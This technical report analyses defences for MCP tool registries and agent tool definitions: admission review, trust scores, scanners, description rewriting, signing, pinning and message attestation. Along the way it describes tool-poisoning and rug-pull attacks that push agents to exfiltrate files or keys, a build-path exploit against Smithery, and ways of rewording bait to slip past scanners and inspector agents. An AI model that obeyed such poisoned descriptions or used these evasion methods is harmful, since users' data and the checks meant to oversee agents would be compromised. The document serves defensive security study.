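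The software has to enforce the review, because a company that only tells its administrators to consult each other would depend on the honesty of the person it is trying to guard against. In the paper's step-by-step process, a single administrator submits a tool and the registry stores it. The registry would instead have to hold each new entry until a different account approved it, and no administrator should be able to create that second account alone.

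Any change that affects what agents can reach needs the same two approvals as a new tool. The rogue administrator in the example also changes the access policy, and could do similar damage by giving an approved tool a new address.

Finally, the second reviewer needs enough information to notice a problem. The entry for `SecureCodeAnalyzerV2` looks like an ordinary product, so a reviewer who sees only a name and a description would probably approve it. A careful reviewer might question why it needs full access to every code repository, or ask the supposed maker whether the server is genuine. InfoQ also warns that simple allow-or-deny gates produce so many false alarms that operators learn to approve changes without reading them.

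The Monitoring service offers some protection if the review fails, because it logs what administrators register and change. These logs help investigators only if the rogue administrator cannot edit them, and agents may already have used the tool by the time anyone reads them.

Narajala and colleagues report no experiments on their system. They outline how a company could build it from common software, and leave simulated attacks and speed measurements to others or to later work. Even without a test, the case that the design stops outsiders is fairly strong, because people who can't write to a catalogue can't add false entries to it. Protection against insiders and deceptive submissions depends on how well the reviewers do their job. An experiment would need to measure how many malicious tools they approve and how many legitimate ones they delay or reject. Narajala and colleagues acknowledge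 that administrators could become a bottleneck, but without such figures a company can't tell how much security it would gain in exchange for the delays.

### When the registry itself is the target

A registry that also builds and hosts servers gives attackers another way in. Researchers at the security company GitGuardian showed this in 2025 by breaking into Smithery's hosting system.

To have Smithery host a server, a developer submitted a code repository with a configuration file called `smithery.yaml`. One setting specified which folder Smithery's build machine should use. According to HEAL Security's description of the attack, the researchers set this to `..`, which means "the folder above", so the machine used its own home directory instead of the submitted repository. It then ran the researchers' build instructions as it would any customer's, and these sent a list of the files in that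 directory to an outside address.

One of those files contained an access token for Fly.io, the cloud company that ran Smithery's servers. Smithery needed the token only to store and fetch container images, but the token also gave control over the machines running 3,243 applications, most of them MCP servers. An attacker could have used it to steal the passwords and API keys that customers' servers used to reach hundreds of other services, potentially affecting thousands of customers. Johnson (2026), in *How Secure Is Your MCP Gateway?*, dates the disclosure to June 2025 and says that Smithery fixed the flaw within 48 hours. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone else had exploited it.

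A simple admission rule would have caught this submission by rejecting any build path that leads outside the submitted repository. A name check would not have helped, because the researchers had no need to impersonate anyone. Smithery had introduced a scan of tool descriptions in April 2025, according to *Registry-level MCP security* (2025), but that would not have helped either, because the harmful setting was in the build configuration file. A human reviewer could have spotted it only by reading that file before the build began.

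Smithery could also have limited the damage from a submission that got through. If it had run each build on an isolated machine with no valuable credentials, the researchers would have found nothing worth stealing, and a token restricted to container images would not have given them control of the servers. The official registry avoids this risk because it neither builds nor hosts code. Its users instead depend on the security of npm, Docker Hub and whoever operates each remote server.

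## Trust scores and tool inspection

An administrator approves or rejects a tool at one point in time, so the decision doesn't reflect a serious flaw found later in one of the tool's libraries, or a developer who later stops fixing bugs. Some registry designs therefore add a trust score that changes as new information arrives. Other defences inspect the tool's definition, code or behaviour.

### What goes into a trust score

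Narajala and colleagues propose that the registry compute a score for every tool from four main kinds of information:

- how up to date the tool's version is
- how severe the known flaws in its dependencies are (the outside libraries it uses)
- how well its vendor has fixed flaws in the past
- whether there are signs that attackers are exploiting it

The registry finds the flaws by checking each component listed in the tool's software bill of materials against public vulnerability databases, which rate severity from 0 to 10. It recalculates the tool's trust score when the databases or the tool's dependencies change.

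The trust score can be a number from 0 to 100 or a grade of low, medium or high. The document summariser in the paper's running example scores 92. An agent can ask the registry to show only tools above a certain score, and an administrator can write a minimum score into an access policy. Each time an agent requests access to the summariser, the access service compares the tool's current score with that minimum. If researchers publish a severe flaw in one of the summariser's libraries, its score could fall below the minimum and the next request could fail, even though nobody has edited the policy. This fits zero trust well because an earlier approval doesn't guarantee later access.

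Narajala and colleagues publish no formula or weights for the trust score. They suggest methods ranging from simple rules to a weighted model and leave the details to future work. Nobody can therefore reproduce the score of 92, and a company that sets a minimum of 80 cannot tell from the paper which tools it would exclude.

### A worked score

This example uses invented weights and values to show how such a score could work. Each input ranges from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. One tool is old and benign but has known flaws. The other is new and malicious, and its description contains hidden instructions to steal files.

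| Input | Weight | Old honest tool | New malicious tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 20% | 50 (two releases behind) | 100 (latest release) |
| Known flaws in dependencies | 40% | 25 (worst flaw rated 7.5 out of 10) | 100 (none) |
| Patching history | 20% | 60 (slow but regular fixes) | 50 (no history, so a neutral value) |
| Signs of exploitation | 20% | 100 (none) | 100 (none) |
| Total | 100% | 52 | 90 |

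The honest tool scores 0.2 × 50 + 0.4 × 25 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 52. The malicious tool scores 0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 90. With a minimum score of 70, the policy would block the honest tool and allow the malicious one.

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem, because no formula can separate two tools that have identical inputs. If the company gave a tool with no patching history a zero for that input, the malicious tool would still score 80. Patching history would need a weight of more than 30% to push that score below 70, and then every new honest tool with the same clean record would fail too.

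These inputs mostly measure whether a developer has neglected a tool's security. Vulnerability databases list flaws that someone has already reported, and a malicious instruction hidden in a new tool's description is unlikely to be among them. The score could fall once victims report an attack, but that would protect only later users. A high score is therefore not evidence that the developer is honest, though a low score is still useful because attackers can exploit flaws in an honest developer's tool.

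### How well visible signals predict flaws

Some obvious signals work poorly even as measures of neglect. Kraishan compared the security findings for 14,353 servers with information visible to users. Servers whose code had changed within the past 180 days were about as likely to have a high-severity finding as the rest. One likely reason is that nearly all the servers had changed that recently, as the median repository had last changed 16 days earlier.

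Popularity was also a weak guide. A server's number of GitHub stars did not correlate with its number of findings. Popular servers did somewhat better when Kraishan compared those of similar size and age, but a model that combined popularity, size, age, maintenance and licence still explained little of the differences between servers.

Unannounced changes were more informative. Servers that had changed their description or address while keeping the same identifiers had about three times the odds of a high-severity finding. A registry could detect these changes from its own records, without access to source code. Kraishan suggests that both the changes and the flaws reflect careless development. All these results depend on a scanner whose findings were often wrong. The study also did not test patching history or reported flaws in dependencies, two of the main inputs that Narajala and colleagues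 propose.

*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) scored remote servers on how closely they followed the protocol's recommendations. The researchers connected to 76 servers and recorded details such as whether each used an encrypted connection and whether its tools' parameters had types and descriptions. A careful attacker can satisfy all of these checks. The researchers couldn't collect the details from servers that required a login, although requiring one is good security practice.

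NVIDIA's SkillSpector instead searches agent skills (packages of instructions for agents) for 71 patterns associated with vulnerabilities. It gives a risk score from 0 to 100, according to Agent Security Index's *MCP gateway vs MCP scanner* (2026). Buyers therefore need to know what each score measures before comparing scores.

### What scanners look for

A scanner examines a tool's content, usually before anyone connects it. Many scanners request the server's tool list and search the definitions for hidden instructions. Cisco's MCP Scanner can search them using fixed text patterns, a language model, Cisco's online inspection service, or all three.

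Language models can catch wording that a fixed pattern misses, but they cost more to run. *MCP-DPT* describes a defence that limits this cost by blocking obvious attacks with patterns, passing the rest to a small trained classifier, and using a language model only for uncertain cases.

Other scanners analyse source code. Most of these look for mistakes by honest developers, such as a tool that lets a user run any command on the server. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) also looks for flaws that appear only when an agent combines tools. In its example, one tool runs commands but refuses any that contain `rm`, which deletes files, and a second tool writes files. An attacker can use the second tool to save a script containing `rm`, then use the first to run it. The command that runs the script doesn't contain `rm`, so the first tool accepts it.

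Shen and colleagues checked five scanners and proxies against their list of 38 threats. Each tool covered between two and four threats, and together the five covered only ten.

### How accurate scanners are

In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) modified real MCP servers to behave maliciously and tested Cisco's scanner on them, using only its text patterns and not its language model. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the sessions in which an attack took effect and 16.3% of the others, so its warnings were no better than chance. Some of the other sessions also involved a modified server whose attack never took effect, so not every flag among them was a false alarm.

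The scanner missed attacks for two main reasons. First, its patterns matched phrases from published attacks, such as "sidenote required", which resembles Invariant Labs' demonstration with the `add` tool. King and colleagues worded the same kind of order differently, for example by presenting the theft of an SSH key as a compliance rule. Second, 52 of their 82 malicious modifications changed only what the server did and left the tool list unchanged, so no scanner that reads only definitions could have found them.

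King and colleagues had more success with software that also recorded what each tool did on the computer, such as which files it opened and which addresses it contacted. One of their detectors caught 92.2% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the sessions without attacks. But they had trained it on other sessions from the same collection, so it may do worse against unfamiliar attacks. It also analyses a session only after it ends, when data may already have been stolen.

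Adding a language model to a scanner does not make up for missing information. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) tested Cisco's scanner, with GPT-5.4 as a judge, on 130 servers with known coding flaws and 130 without. The scanner missed 95 of the flawed servers and wrongly flagged 32 of the clean ones. The judge worked from descriptions, so it mistook powerful tools for dangerous ones and could not detect flaws in the code.

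The researchers' own system traces a user's input through the code and then tries to exploit any flaw it finds. It missed ten of the 130 flawed servers and flagged no clean ones, but the comparison favours it because it had discovered 67 of those flawed servers itself. It also takes about 15 minutes per server, and the test did not cover hidden instructions.

Zha and colleagues ran several scanners on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported flaw by hand:

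| Scanner | Flaws reported | Flaws confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| SCAN-MCP (their own) | 150 | 124 | 83% |

Cisco's result is better than it looks. In this test, the scanner checked whether each tool's code matched its description, and it raised only two false alarms across 100 servers. Zha and colleagues assumed the servers were honest, so their test can't measure how often the scanner would catch a dishonest one.

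The table also doesn't show what each scanner missed. AI-Infra-Guard found 43 genuine flaws that SCAN-MCP missed, and SCAN-MCP found 78 single-tool flaws that AI-Infra-Guard missed. A company that can handle the extra review would find more flaws by running both.

A scanner can flag so many servers that a reviewer still has to decide where to start. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) reports that an automated analysis of source code flagged 2,818 of 4,292 servers, about two thirds, for potential vulnerabilities.

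### Why many alarms are false

Even an accurate scanner produces many false alarms if few servers are malicious. Suppose a company scans 1,000 servers and 5.5% of them contain poisoned tools, the share that Hasan and colleagues reported. Suppose also that the scanner catches 90% of poisoned servers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which is far better than Cisco's patterns did in King and colleagues' test. The scanner would flag about 50 poisoned servers and 47 clean ones, so nearly half of its alerts would be false.

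The scanner catches about 50 of the 55 poisoned servers (0.9 × 55). It also flags about 47 of the 945 clean servers (0.05 × 945), so only about half of its 97 alarms are correct.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Poisoned servers | Caught | Clean servers flagged | True alarms per 1,000 servers | False alarms per 1,000 servers | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 90% | 5% | 50 | 47 | 51% |
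| 0.09% | 90% | 5% | 0.8 | 50 | 2% |
| 5.5% | 15.9% | 16.3% | 9 | 154 | 5% |

The second row uses the recalculated upper limit for overt poisoning in Kraishan's scan. At that rate, a reviewer would work through about 60 false alarms for each real one. The third row applies King and colleagues' results to the higher rate of poisoning. A flagged server would then be about as likely to be poisoned as one picked at random, though this is only a rough guide because King and colleagues counted sessions, not servers.

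Whether the assumed scanner is useful depends on what the company does with an alarm. If people review every flagged server, they examine 97 servers instead of 1,000 and still find most of the poisoned ones. Blocking every flagged server automatically would also cut off access to 47 clean servers. If 5.5% of servers are poisoned, the scanner could wrongly flag only about 0.6% of clean servers for nine out of ten alarms to be correct.

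### Writing the description from the code

A company can replace a suspicious tool description instead of judging it. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that discards the developer's description and writes a new one from the tool's code.

This also deals with exaggerated claims, which a scanner may miss because they contain no harmful instruction. Ye and colleagues give the example of two servers that look up programming documentation, Context7 and Exa. In its tool description, Exa promises the "highest quality" results and strongly encourages the model to use its tool for any coding task, so a model may choose Exa even when the user has asked for Context7.

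The system, called TRUSTDESC, works in three stages:

1. It finds the function that runs when an agent calls the tool and traces the other code that this function can reach. A language model then removes any parts that the tool never uses. In one server for finding academic papers, for example, a shared function can filter results by year, but the search tool never gives it a year. With that code left in, the new description might advertise a filter that doesn't work.
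2. It deletes all comments from the code, because an attacker could write anything in them. It also shortens the names of functions and variables to 20 characters and uses a language model to remove promotional words from them. A model then writes a summary, a list of features and an input schema.
3. It turns the description's claims into small tasks and has an agent try them. In one case, the first draft claimed that a spreadsheet tool would add a missing equals sign to a formula. The agent tried this and got an error, so the system corrected the description.

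Ye and colleagues tested TRUSTDESC on 52 tools from 12 real MCP servers. An agent completed 84.1% of 208 tasks with the developers' descriptions and an average of 87.7% with the ones TRUSTDESC wrote. The new descriptions may have had an advantage, because the researchers used them to create half the tasks. Still, the result suggests that a description can be replaced without making the tool harder to use. With the cheapest commercial model they tested, each description cost about 1.3 cents and took 26 seconds to write.

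The researchers also tested whether the descriptions would steer an agent away from worse tools. They took one tool from each server, made lower-quality copies, and had TRUSTDESC describe both versions. The agent then chose between the original and a copy, so an agent choosing at random would have picked the copy half the time.

| Change to the copy | How often the agent chose it |
|---|---|
| Security checks removed | 41.6% |
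| One feature disabled | 18.8% |
| Two features disabled | 14.5% |

The results for the individual models average 14.2% in the last case, slightly below the figure Ye and colleagues report. The agent usually noticed missing features but was much less sensitive to missing security checks. The test also didn't include developer-written descriptions for comparison, so it doesn't show how much TRUSTDESC improved the agent's choices.

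Ye and colleagues tested the system on seven poisoned tools from published attacks, including Invariant Labs' `add` and `get_fact_of_the_day`. None of the harmful or misleading wording appeared in the new descriptions.

An attacker who knows how TRUSTDESC works could put misleading words in the names of functions and variables. To test this, Ye and colleagues had a language model rename them over 15 rounds, using feedback from each round to make the tool more attractive to the agent. The agent chose the altered tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, with no upward trend, and they conclude that the system resists this attack. Even without a trend, an attacker could publish the version that did best. But some of the variation may be chance, so the attacker would have to retest that version to know whether its advantage is real.

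TRUSTDESC's larger limitation is that it assumes the code itself is not malicious, leaving data theft and similar attacks to malware scanners. It also needs the source code, so it cannot describe a closed or remote server whose code outsiders cannot inspect. Each description matches only the code it was generated from, so the system has to write a new one whenever the code changes.

### Trust tiers for tools on web pages

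A tool's behaviour while it runs can provide evidence missing from its description. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) combines such evidence with a check of where the tool came from. The system protects agents that use WebMCP, a proposed standard that lets web pages offer tools through the browser.

Browsers separate websites by *origin*, which is roughly the site's address. But all the scripts on a page share its origin, even if different companies wrote them. An online shop's page might contain the shop's own code and an advertising script. An attacker who takes over the advertising script can register tools alongside the shop's.

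WebMCP-Phalanx sorts tools into three tiers:

| Tier | Condition | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Verified origin, and the tool behaves as it declared | The agent may use it directly |
| Yellow | Verified origin, but the tool declares that it changes its surroundings | The system briefly checks its content |
| Red | No verified origin, or the tool breaks its declaration | The system isolates or blocks it |

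If a tool declares that it only reads data but then contacts an outside address, the system moves it to red. This limits further harm but cannot undo the first transmission.

To verify origin, the browser gives each script a credential when the script registers a tool. A script must present this credential, which other scripts cannot forge, to replace or remove the tool. In tests, this reduced successful attempts to replace or remove another script's tool from 20 out of 20 to none.

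However, the origin check cannot catch the compromised advertising script, because the browser gives a credential to every script that registers a tool. The attacker's script receives a valid credential, and its tool has the same verified origin as the shop's own tools. The credential shows that a script controls a particular tool, but not who wrote the script or whether the shop trusts it.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of this gap by hiding instructions in tool descriptions and in the results that tools returned. They compared four levels of protection, with 80 attempts for each:

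| Protection | Successful attacks through descriptions | Successful attacks through results |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 42 |
| Trust tiers only | 71 | 38 |
| Tiers, plus rules that strip out text | 25 | 2 |
| Tiers, plus inspection by a second agent | 0 | 2 |

The tiers alone made almost no difference. Most of the protection came from the second agent, which reads suspicious content but has no permission to call tools, so it could do little damage itself if fooled.

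The second agent is also vulnerable to an attacker who knows how it works. When Lee and colleagues gave an attacker the agent's instructions and feedback on each attempt, the attacker got past it with 15 of 16 malicious descriptions, usually after a single rewrite. The attacker moved the bait from the description to the tool's name. If the name fits the user's task, the main agent may call the tool before the inspection finishes. Lee and colleagues recommend holding back every call until the system has checked all the text the main agent can see, including tool names.

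Fixing the origin check would require changing WebMCP so that the browser records which script registered each tool and the website declares which scripts it trusts to offer tools. Websites can already give browsers a similar list of sources from which a page may load scripts. Without these changes, the browser cannot distinguish a script that a shop loaded to offer tools to its customers' agents from one it loaded only to show advertisements. Lee and colleagues did not test the changes.

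## Signing and pinning tool definitions

A review or scan of a tool definition covers only the text the server sent at the time. To rely on the result later, a host needs evidence of who published the definition and that it hasn't changed. Hashes and digital signatures can provide that evidence.

### How ETDI checks a definition

The Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI) is a proposed extension to MCP that uses both techniques. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, designed it to stop impersonation and rug pulls. One of their examples is a tool called SecureDocs Scanner from a fictional company, TrustedSoft. ETDI would handle it like this:

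1. TrustedSoft creates a pair of keys and makes the public one available to MCP clients.
2. It writes a definition containing the tool's name, description, input and output schemas, version number and required permissions. It signs all of this with the private key.
3. The user's client receives the definition and checks the signature with TrustedSoft's public key. If the check fails, the client rejects the tool.
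4. The client looks for an earlier approval of the same tool. If there is none, it asks the user to approve the tool.
5. If there is an earlier approval, the client compares the version numbers. If they are the same, it also compares the hashes. It asks the user again if the version is newer or the content has changed.
6. The client stores the approved version number, hash and permissions for the next comparison.

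An attacker can copy the scanner's name and description and claim to be TrustedSoft, but can't produce a valid signature without TrustedSoft's private key. The copy fails at step 3, as long as the client knows which public key belongs to TrustedSoft.

The published pseudocode logs "Tampering detected" if the version is the same but the hash differs. That message is misleading, because the new text has already passed the signature check. Unless someone has stolen the key, the developer probably signed two different texts under one version number.

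### Rollback to an older version

The pseudocode handles an older version differently from every other change:

| Definition the client receives | What the pseudocode does |
|---|---|
| Invalid signature | Rejects the tool |
| Valid signature, no earlier approval | Asks the user |
| Same version, same hash | Accepts it |
| Same version, different hash | Asks the user again |
| Newer version | Asks the user again |
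| Older version | Logs a warning and accepts it |

The code includes a comment that whether to allow, warn about or block older versions is a "policy decision", but no code implements that decision. The function goes on to store the older definition as the approved one.

An attacker could use this to bring back a weakness that the developer has fixed. Suppose version 1.0 of the scanner asked for access to every folder, and version 2.0 needs only one. A user who installed version 2.0 has never approved the wider access. An attacker who takes over the server but not the signing key can send out version 1.0 again with its original, valid signature. The client logs a warning but records the wider permissions as approved.

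A dishonest developer doesn't need an old definition. They can write a new poisoned description, label it version 0.9 and sign it. When the version is older, the pseudocode doesn't compare hashes or prompt the user, so this rug pull succeeds.

To close the gap, a client could refuse any version lower than the highest one it has approved. A developer who needs to withdraw a faulty release could publish the old text under a higher version number, and the client would then ask the user to approve it as usual.

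The pseudocode also stores each approval under the tool's ID without recording the developer's key. If two developers can use the same ID, one developer's tool could appear to be an update of the other's. Bhatt and colleagues call the code simplified, so a full implementation may handle these cases. They published a prototype, but no measurements of how many attacks it stops or how often it interrupts users.

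### How keys reach the client

The paper suggests three ways to distribute public keys. The maker of the host application can include the keys in the software, but must issue an update to add a developer or replace a stolen key. A trusted key registry is easier to update, but an attacker who controls it can substitute their own keys. The third option is a public key infrastructure, in which certificate authorities vouch for keys as they do for websites. Its protection depends on how carefully the authorities check identities, and an attacker might still get a certificate for a similar name.

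Bhatt and colleagues also propose a version based on OAuth, a widely used standard for issuing access tokens. An identity provider, a service that vouches for developers, issues each tool a signed token containing its ID, version and permissions. The client checks that the token comes from an identity provider it trusts and that its details match the tool's definition. A host then needs keys from a few identity providers instead of thousands of developers, and a provider can revoke a compromised developer's credentials. ETDI can also consult a policy engine before each call to decide whether the tool has permission for that action.

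The OAuth version still needs the hash comparison. If a developer rewrites the description but keeps the version number and permissions, the old token still matches. The paper says only that changes made without a new token "may" lead to detection. Adding a hash of the definition to the token would link the token to the exact text.

### Pinning a definition

Pinning doesn't require the developer's cooperation. A host or gateway stores the hash of each approved definition and holds back any later version that doesn't match. InfoQ published a design and sample code for doing this at a gateway.

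The gateway first has to put the definition into a standard, or *canonical*, form, because two JSON files with the same information will have different hashes if their spacing or field order differs. RFC 8785 specifies such a form. According to Assay's *SPEC Tool Signing v1*, RFC 8785 sorts the fields, removes the spaces between elements, fixes the format of numbers and leaves the characters in text unchanged. InfoQ's sample code does some of this itself, but the article recommends RFC 8785 for real deployments.

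Suppose a reviewer approves an email tool with this canonical form:

```json
{"description":"Send an email after the user confirms the draft.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"body":{"type":"string"},"to":{"type":"string"}},"required":["to","body"],"type":"object"},"name":"send_email"}
```

The gateway computes its SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 hexadecimal digits, and stores it with the text. Later, the server changes one word:

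```json
{"description":"Send an email before the user confirms the draft.","inputSchema":{"properties":{"body":{"type":"string"},"to":{"type":"string"}},"required":["to","body"],"type":"object"},"name":"send_email"}
```

The new hash doesn't match the approved one, so the gateway holds the definition back. The gateway also needs the approved text, because the hashes don't show what changed. It compares that text with the new definition and shows the reviewer that "after" has become "before".

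During the review, the gateway can suspend the tool or keep giving the model the approved description. The second option hides the new wording from the model, but calls still go to a server that may have changed in other ways.

If the server had only reordered the fields, the canonical form would have stayed the same and nobody would have had to review the change. But the canonical form preserves list order, so changing `["to","body"]` to `["body","to"]` triggers a review even though the meaning is the same.

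Adding an invisible character also changes the hash, but the old and new text may look identical to the reviewer. The review screen should therefore show such characters as visible codes.

A pin protects only the fields it covers. InfoQ describes hashing names, descriptions and parameter schemas, but MCP tool definitions can also contain annotations and output schemas. Shaikh and Montaruli's classification of attacks includes instructions hidden in annotations, so hashing the entire definition is safer.

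The first version of a tool definition also needs a review. InfoQ's code automatically accepts the first definition it receives from a server, so a definition poisoned from the start becomes the approved one.

### When a "cosmetic" change is dangerous

InfoQ's gateway uses a classifier to sort changes to a tool definition into cosmetic and material ones. If the classifier finds only cosmetic changes, the gateway automatically approves the new definition and replaces the stored copy. This is meant to keep the queue for human review short.

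The article doesn't define the classifier. The function that compares definitions is called `diffSchemas`, and the text speaks of separating cosmetic alterations from "substantive schema changes". A classifier that examined only schemas would approve the dangerous edit to the email tool:

| Change | Does the schema change? | Could the tool's use change? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra spaces between JSON elements | No | No, and the canonical form stays the same |
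| "After" becomes "before" | No | Yes |
| The description gains an order to copy in another recipient | No | Yes |
| The description has a spelling correction | No | Probably not, but somebody has to check the meaning |
| The tool gains an optional parameter | Yes | Yes |

It would also approve the rug pull in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, where the attacker put the new instructions in a tool's description.

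Even short edits to a tool's description can matter. In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) edited descriptions using phrases such as "include relevant user context", without adding explicit commands. Models selected the malicious tool 19% of the time when an average of 3.2 tokens (words or parts of words) were changed, and 34% of the time when the average was 11.5. The researchers don't report a rate for unedited descriptions alongside these figures, so the full effect of the edits is unclear.

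A classifier can't simply treat such phrases as suspicious either, because about a quarter of the 420 tool descriptions that Jamshidi and colleagues collected from public examples and documentation contained such wording.

Automatic approval also replaces the stored copy, so the gateway compares the next change with text that a person may never have read. An attacker could therefore alter a description gradually, keeping each change small enough to count as cosmetic.

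A safer design would compare each tool definition with the last version a person approved and send every change in wording to a reviewer. The canonical form already removes differences in spacing and field order, so few changes would remain that are safe to approve automatically. This would take reviewers' time, though a classifier could still help by putting the most suspicious changes first.

### When the client notices a change

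InfoQ's gateway recomputes the hash when a server reconnects or updates. The July 2026 revision of MCP removed the opening handshake and sessions, so a gateway can no longer rely on a reconnection to trigger the check. It should instead check every new tool list before passing it to a model.

The revision also lets clients reuse old tool lists. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) requires a server to send `ttlMs`, the number of milliseconds the client may treat the list as fresh, with each tool list. The documentation uses 300,000, or five minutes, as an example.

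Suppose a client fetches a tool list at 12:00 and the server changes a tool's description at 12:01. The client can use its cached copy until 12:05. If it next needs the list at 12:20, it can't detect the change until it fetches the new version then. A notification from the server would end the caching early, but an attacker who controls the server has no reason to send one. If the 12:20 request fails, the client may keep using the old list.

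This delay does little harm when the wording of a description changes, because the model still has the old version. But the client sends its tool calls to the live server, so a change in the server's code takes effect immediately.

Caching does more damage when a client without pinning fetches a poisoned list, because the client may keep using it after the server's owner has repaired the description. In *TTL for List Results*, which proposed this feature, McCaffrey (2026) warns that a malicious server could set an excessively long caching period. McCaffrey considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore the period and fetch the list again.

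The delay also depends on the software. According to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, the Python development kit sets the caching period to zero by default. A PHP example in Model Context Protocol's *Caching* sets it to one hour and marks the list as public, which allows a shared proxy to give every user the same copy. Checking the list at that proxy can protect all of them, but any attack the check misses can also reach them all.

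A gateway should hash each tool separately. InfoQ's code hashes a server's whole tool list, but a server can offer different tools to different users, and the gateway would wrongly treat those differences as changes. Long lists also arrive in pages that expire separately, so a client could combine an old page with a new one and get a hash that matches neither version of the list.

### What a signature does not prove

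A valid signature shows whose key approved the text, but it doesn't show that the text is harmless or prove anything about the server's code. Assay signs and checks tool definitions, and its *PLAN P56B TOOL DEFINITION DIGEST BINDING 2026q2* (2026) states that a hash of the definition similarly adds no "tool truth" or "implementation truth".

In Bhatt and colleagues' own example of a rug pull, a user approves a tool called Daily Wallpaper, which downloads pictures and changes the desktop background. Weeks later, the provider changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial information and uploads what it finds. The signature and hash checks both pass because the tool is still labeled version 1.0 and its definition hasn't changed.

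ETDI includes a hash of the tool's API contract in the signed definition. An API contract is a document, often in the OpenAPI format, that lists the requests a service accepts and the form of its replies. If the contract changes, its hash changes, and the developer must publish a new version for the user to approve.

This would help when an honest developer changes how a service works and forgets to update the tool definition. It wouldn't stop the wallpaper attack, because the tool can steal files without accepting any new kind of request or changing the form of its replies. The provider also supplies the hash, so a dishonest provider can leave it unchanged. A client could compare the hash with the published contract, but the contract describes the service's interface, not everything the code does.

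When the server runs on the user's own computer, the host can do better by storing a hash of the program itself and refusing to run a different version without approval. If the wallpaper tool ran locally, the host would detect the changed code, unless the approved program downloaded more code after it started.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% told users to run code directly from a GitHub address without verifying its integrity.

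Outsiders can't normally inspect the code on a remote server. For servers that a company runs itself, InfoQ recommends combining pinning with monitoring which addresses each server contacts and what data it moves. The monitoring could trigger an alert if, for example, a file-search tool began sending requests to an unknown website. In the author's deployments, most servers needed two to three weeks of traffic to establish a stable baseline of normal behaviour.

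### Signing messages

A signed definition doesn't protect the calls and results that follow. MCP relies on TLS, the encryption used for websites, to protect messages in transit, but TLS protects only one connection at a time. If a gateway sits between the client and the server, the client's encrypted connection ends at the gateway, which opens another to the server, so the server can't use TLS to confirm that the gateway forwarded the client's original message.

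The NSA recommends adding signatures inside sensitive MCP messages, together with expiry times and protection against replay. In a replay attack, someone copies a valid message and sends it again. If an agent signs a request to pay a supplier £100, a copy of the request has the same valid signature, so the server might pay twice. If the request also contains an expiry time and a *nonce*, a number that the client never reuses, the server can reject the copy.

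Message signatures make a gateway's filtering harder. If the gateway removes a suspicious sentence from a result, the server's signature no longer matches. The gateway would have to verify the original and sign the edited version with its own key, and the client would have to trust that key.

Developers currently have to add message signatures themselves. *MCP Does Not Stand for Misuse Cryptography Protocol* (2025) warns that mistakes in such custom code may let attackers forge responses or alter sensitive requests.

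Maloyan and Namiot propose a standard method called AttestMCP. Each message includes a timestamp, a nonce, and a code computed from the message's contents and a secret key. A message remains valid for 30 seconds, and the client stores the last 1,000 nonces from each server. If a server sends more than about 33 messages a second (1,000 ÷ 30), the client would discard some nonces while their messages were still valid, and an attacker could replay those messages.

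### Capability attestation

AttestMCP also covers what MCP calls capabilities, the broad features that a server may use, such as offering tools, providing data and *sampling*, in which the server asks the host's model to generate text. In the version of MCP that Maloyan and Namiot analysed, a server declared its own capabilities and nobody verified them. A server could declare that it only provided data and later send the model a prompt through sampling.

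Under *capability attestation*, an outside authority signs a certificate that lists what the server may do. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that companies such as Anthropic and Cursor run these authorities and recognise each other's certificates. A commercial developer would prove control of a web domain, while an open-source developer would prove control of a package registry account. If an attacker took over such an account, the authority would aim to revoke the certificate within four hours.

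The attestation certificate wouldn't stop a rug pull, although InfoQ connects the two. The paper's example certificate lasts for a year and lists general categories such as "tools", without a hash of any tool definition, so a server could rewrite a description and still present a valid certificate. Attestation therefore complements pinning but can't replace it.

The design would also need updating for the current protocol. The July 2026 revision deprecated sampling, which will still work for at least a year, and removed the opening exchange in which servers declared their capabilities.

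### How much signing helped in tests

Maloyan and Namiot tested AttestMCP in 847 attack scenarios with three older models, including GPT-4o. The attack success rate fell from 52.8% to 12.4%, and the extra checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds to each message. But AttestMCP also restricts data flow between servers, and the researchers didn't test the certificates and message codes separately.

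The restrictions on data probably account for much of the improvement. The success rate of attacks that spread from one server to another fell from 61.3% to 8.7%. The paper reports the same 8.7% for a complete ban on passing data between servers, which also cut task completion from 94.2% to 61.8%. Asking the user before each transfer kept task completion at 87.4%, but 31.7% of attacks still succeeded. AttestMCP asks the user by default, so the 8.7% looks optimistic. The test also assumed that users read every request carefully.

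Jamshidi and colleagues did measure signing separately. Their defence has three layers: signatures on tool definitions, a second language model that examines descriptions, and fixed rules that block risky actions. They tested it on three models, including GPT-5.3 and DeepSeek-V3:

| Defence | Tool poisoning attacks blocked | Normal tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.2% | 93.5% | 4.83 seconds |
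| Signed definitions | 47.0% | 91.8% | 5.07 seconds |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 87.1% | 5.47 seconds |
| Second language model | 63.6% | 81.2% | 5.87 seconds |
| All three | 72.2% | 78.4% | 6.45 seconds |

Signing gave the smallest improvement, which makes sense because a description poisoned before signing still has a valid signature. The second model helped much more, since it examined what the descriptions meant, but it also blocked more legitimate calls. With all three layers, the false positive rate was 21.6%, compared with 6.5% without them.

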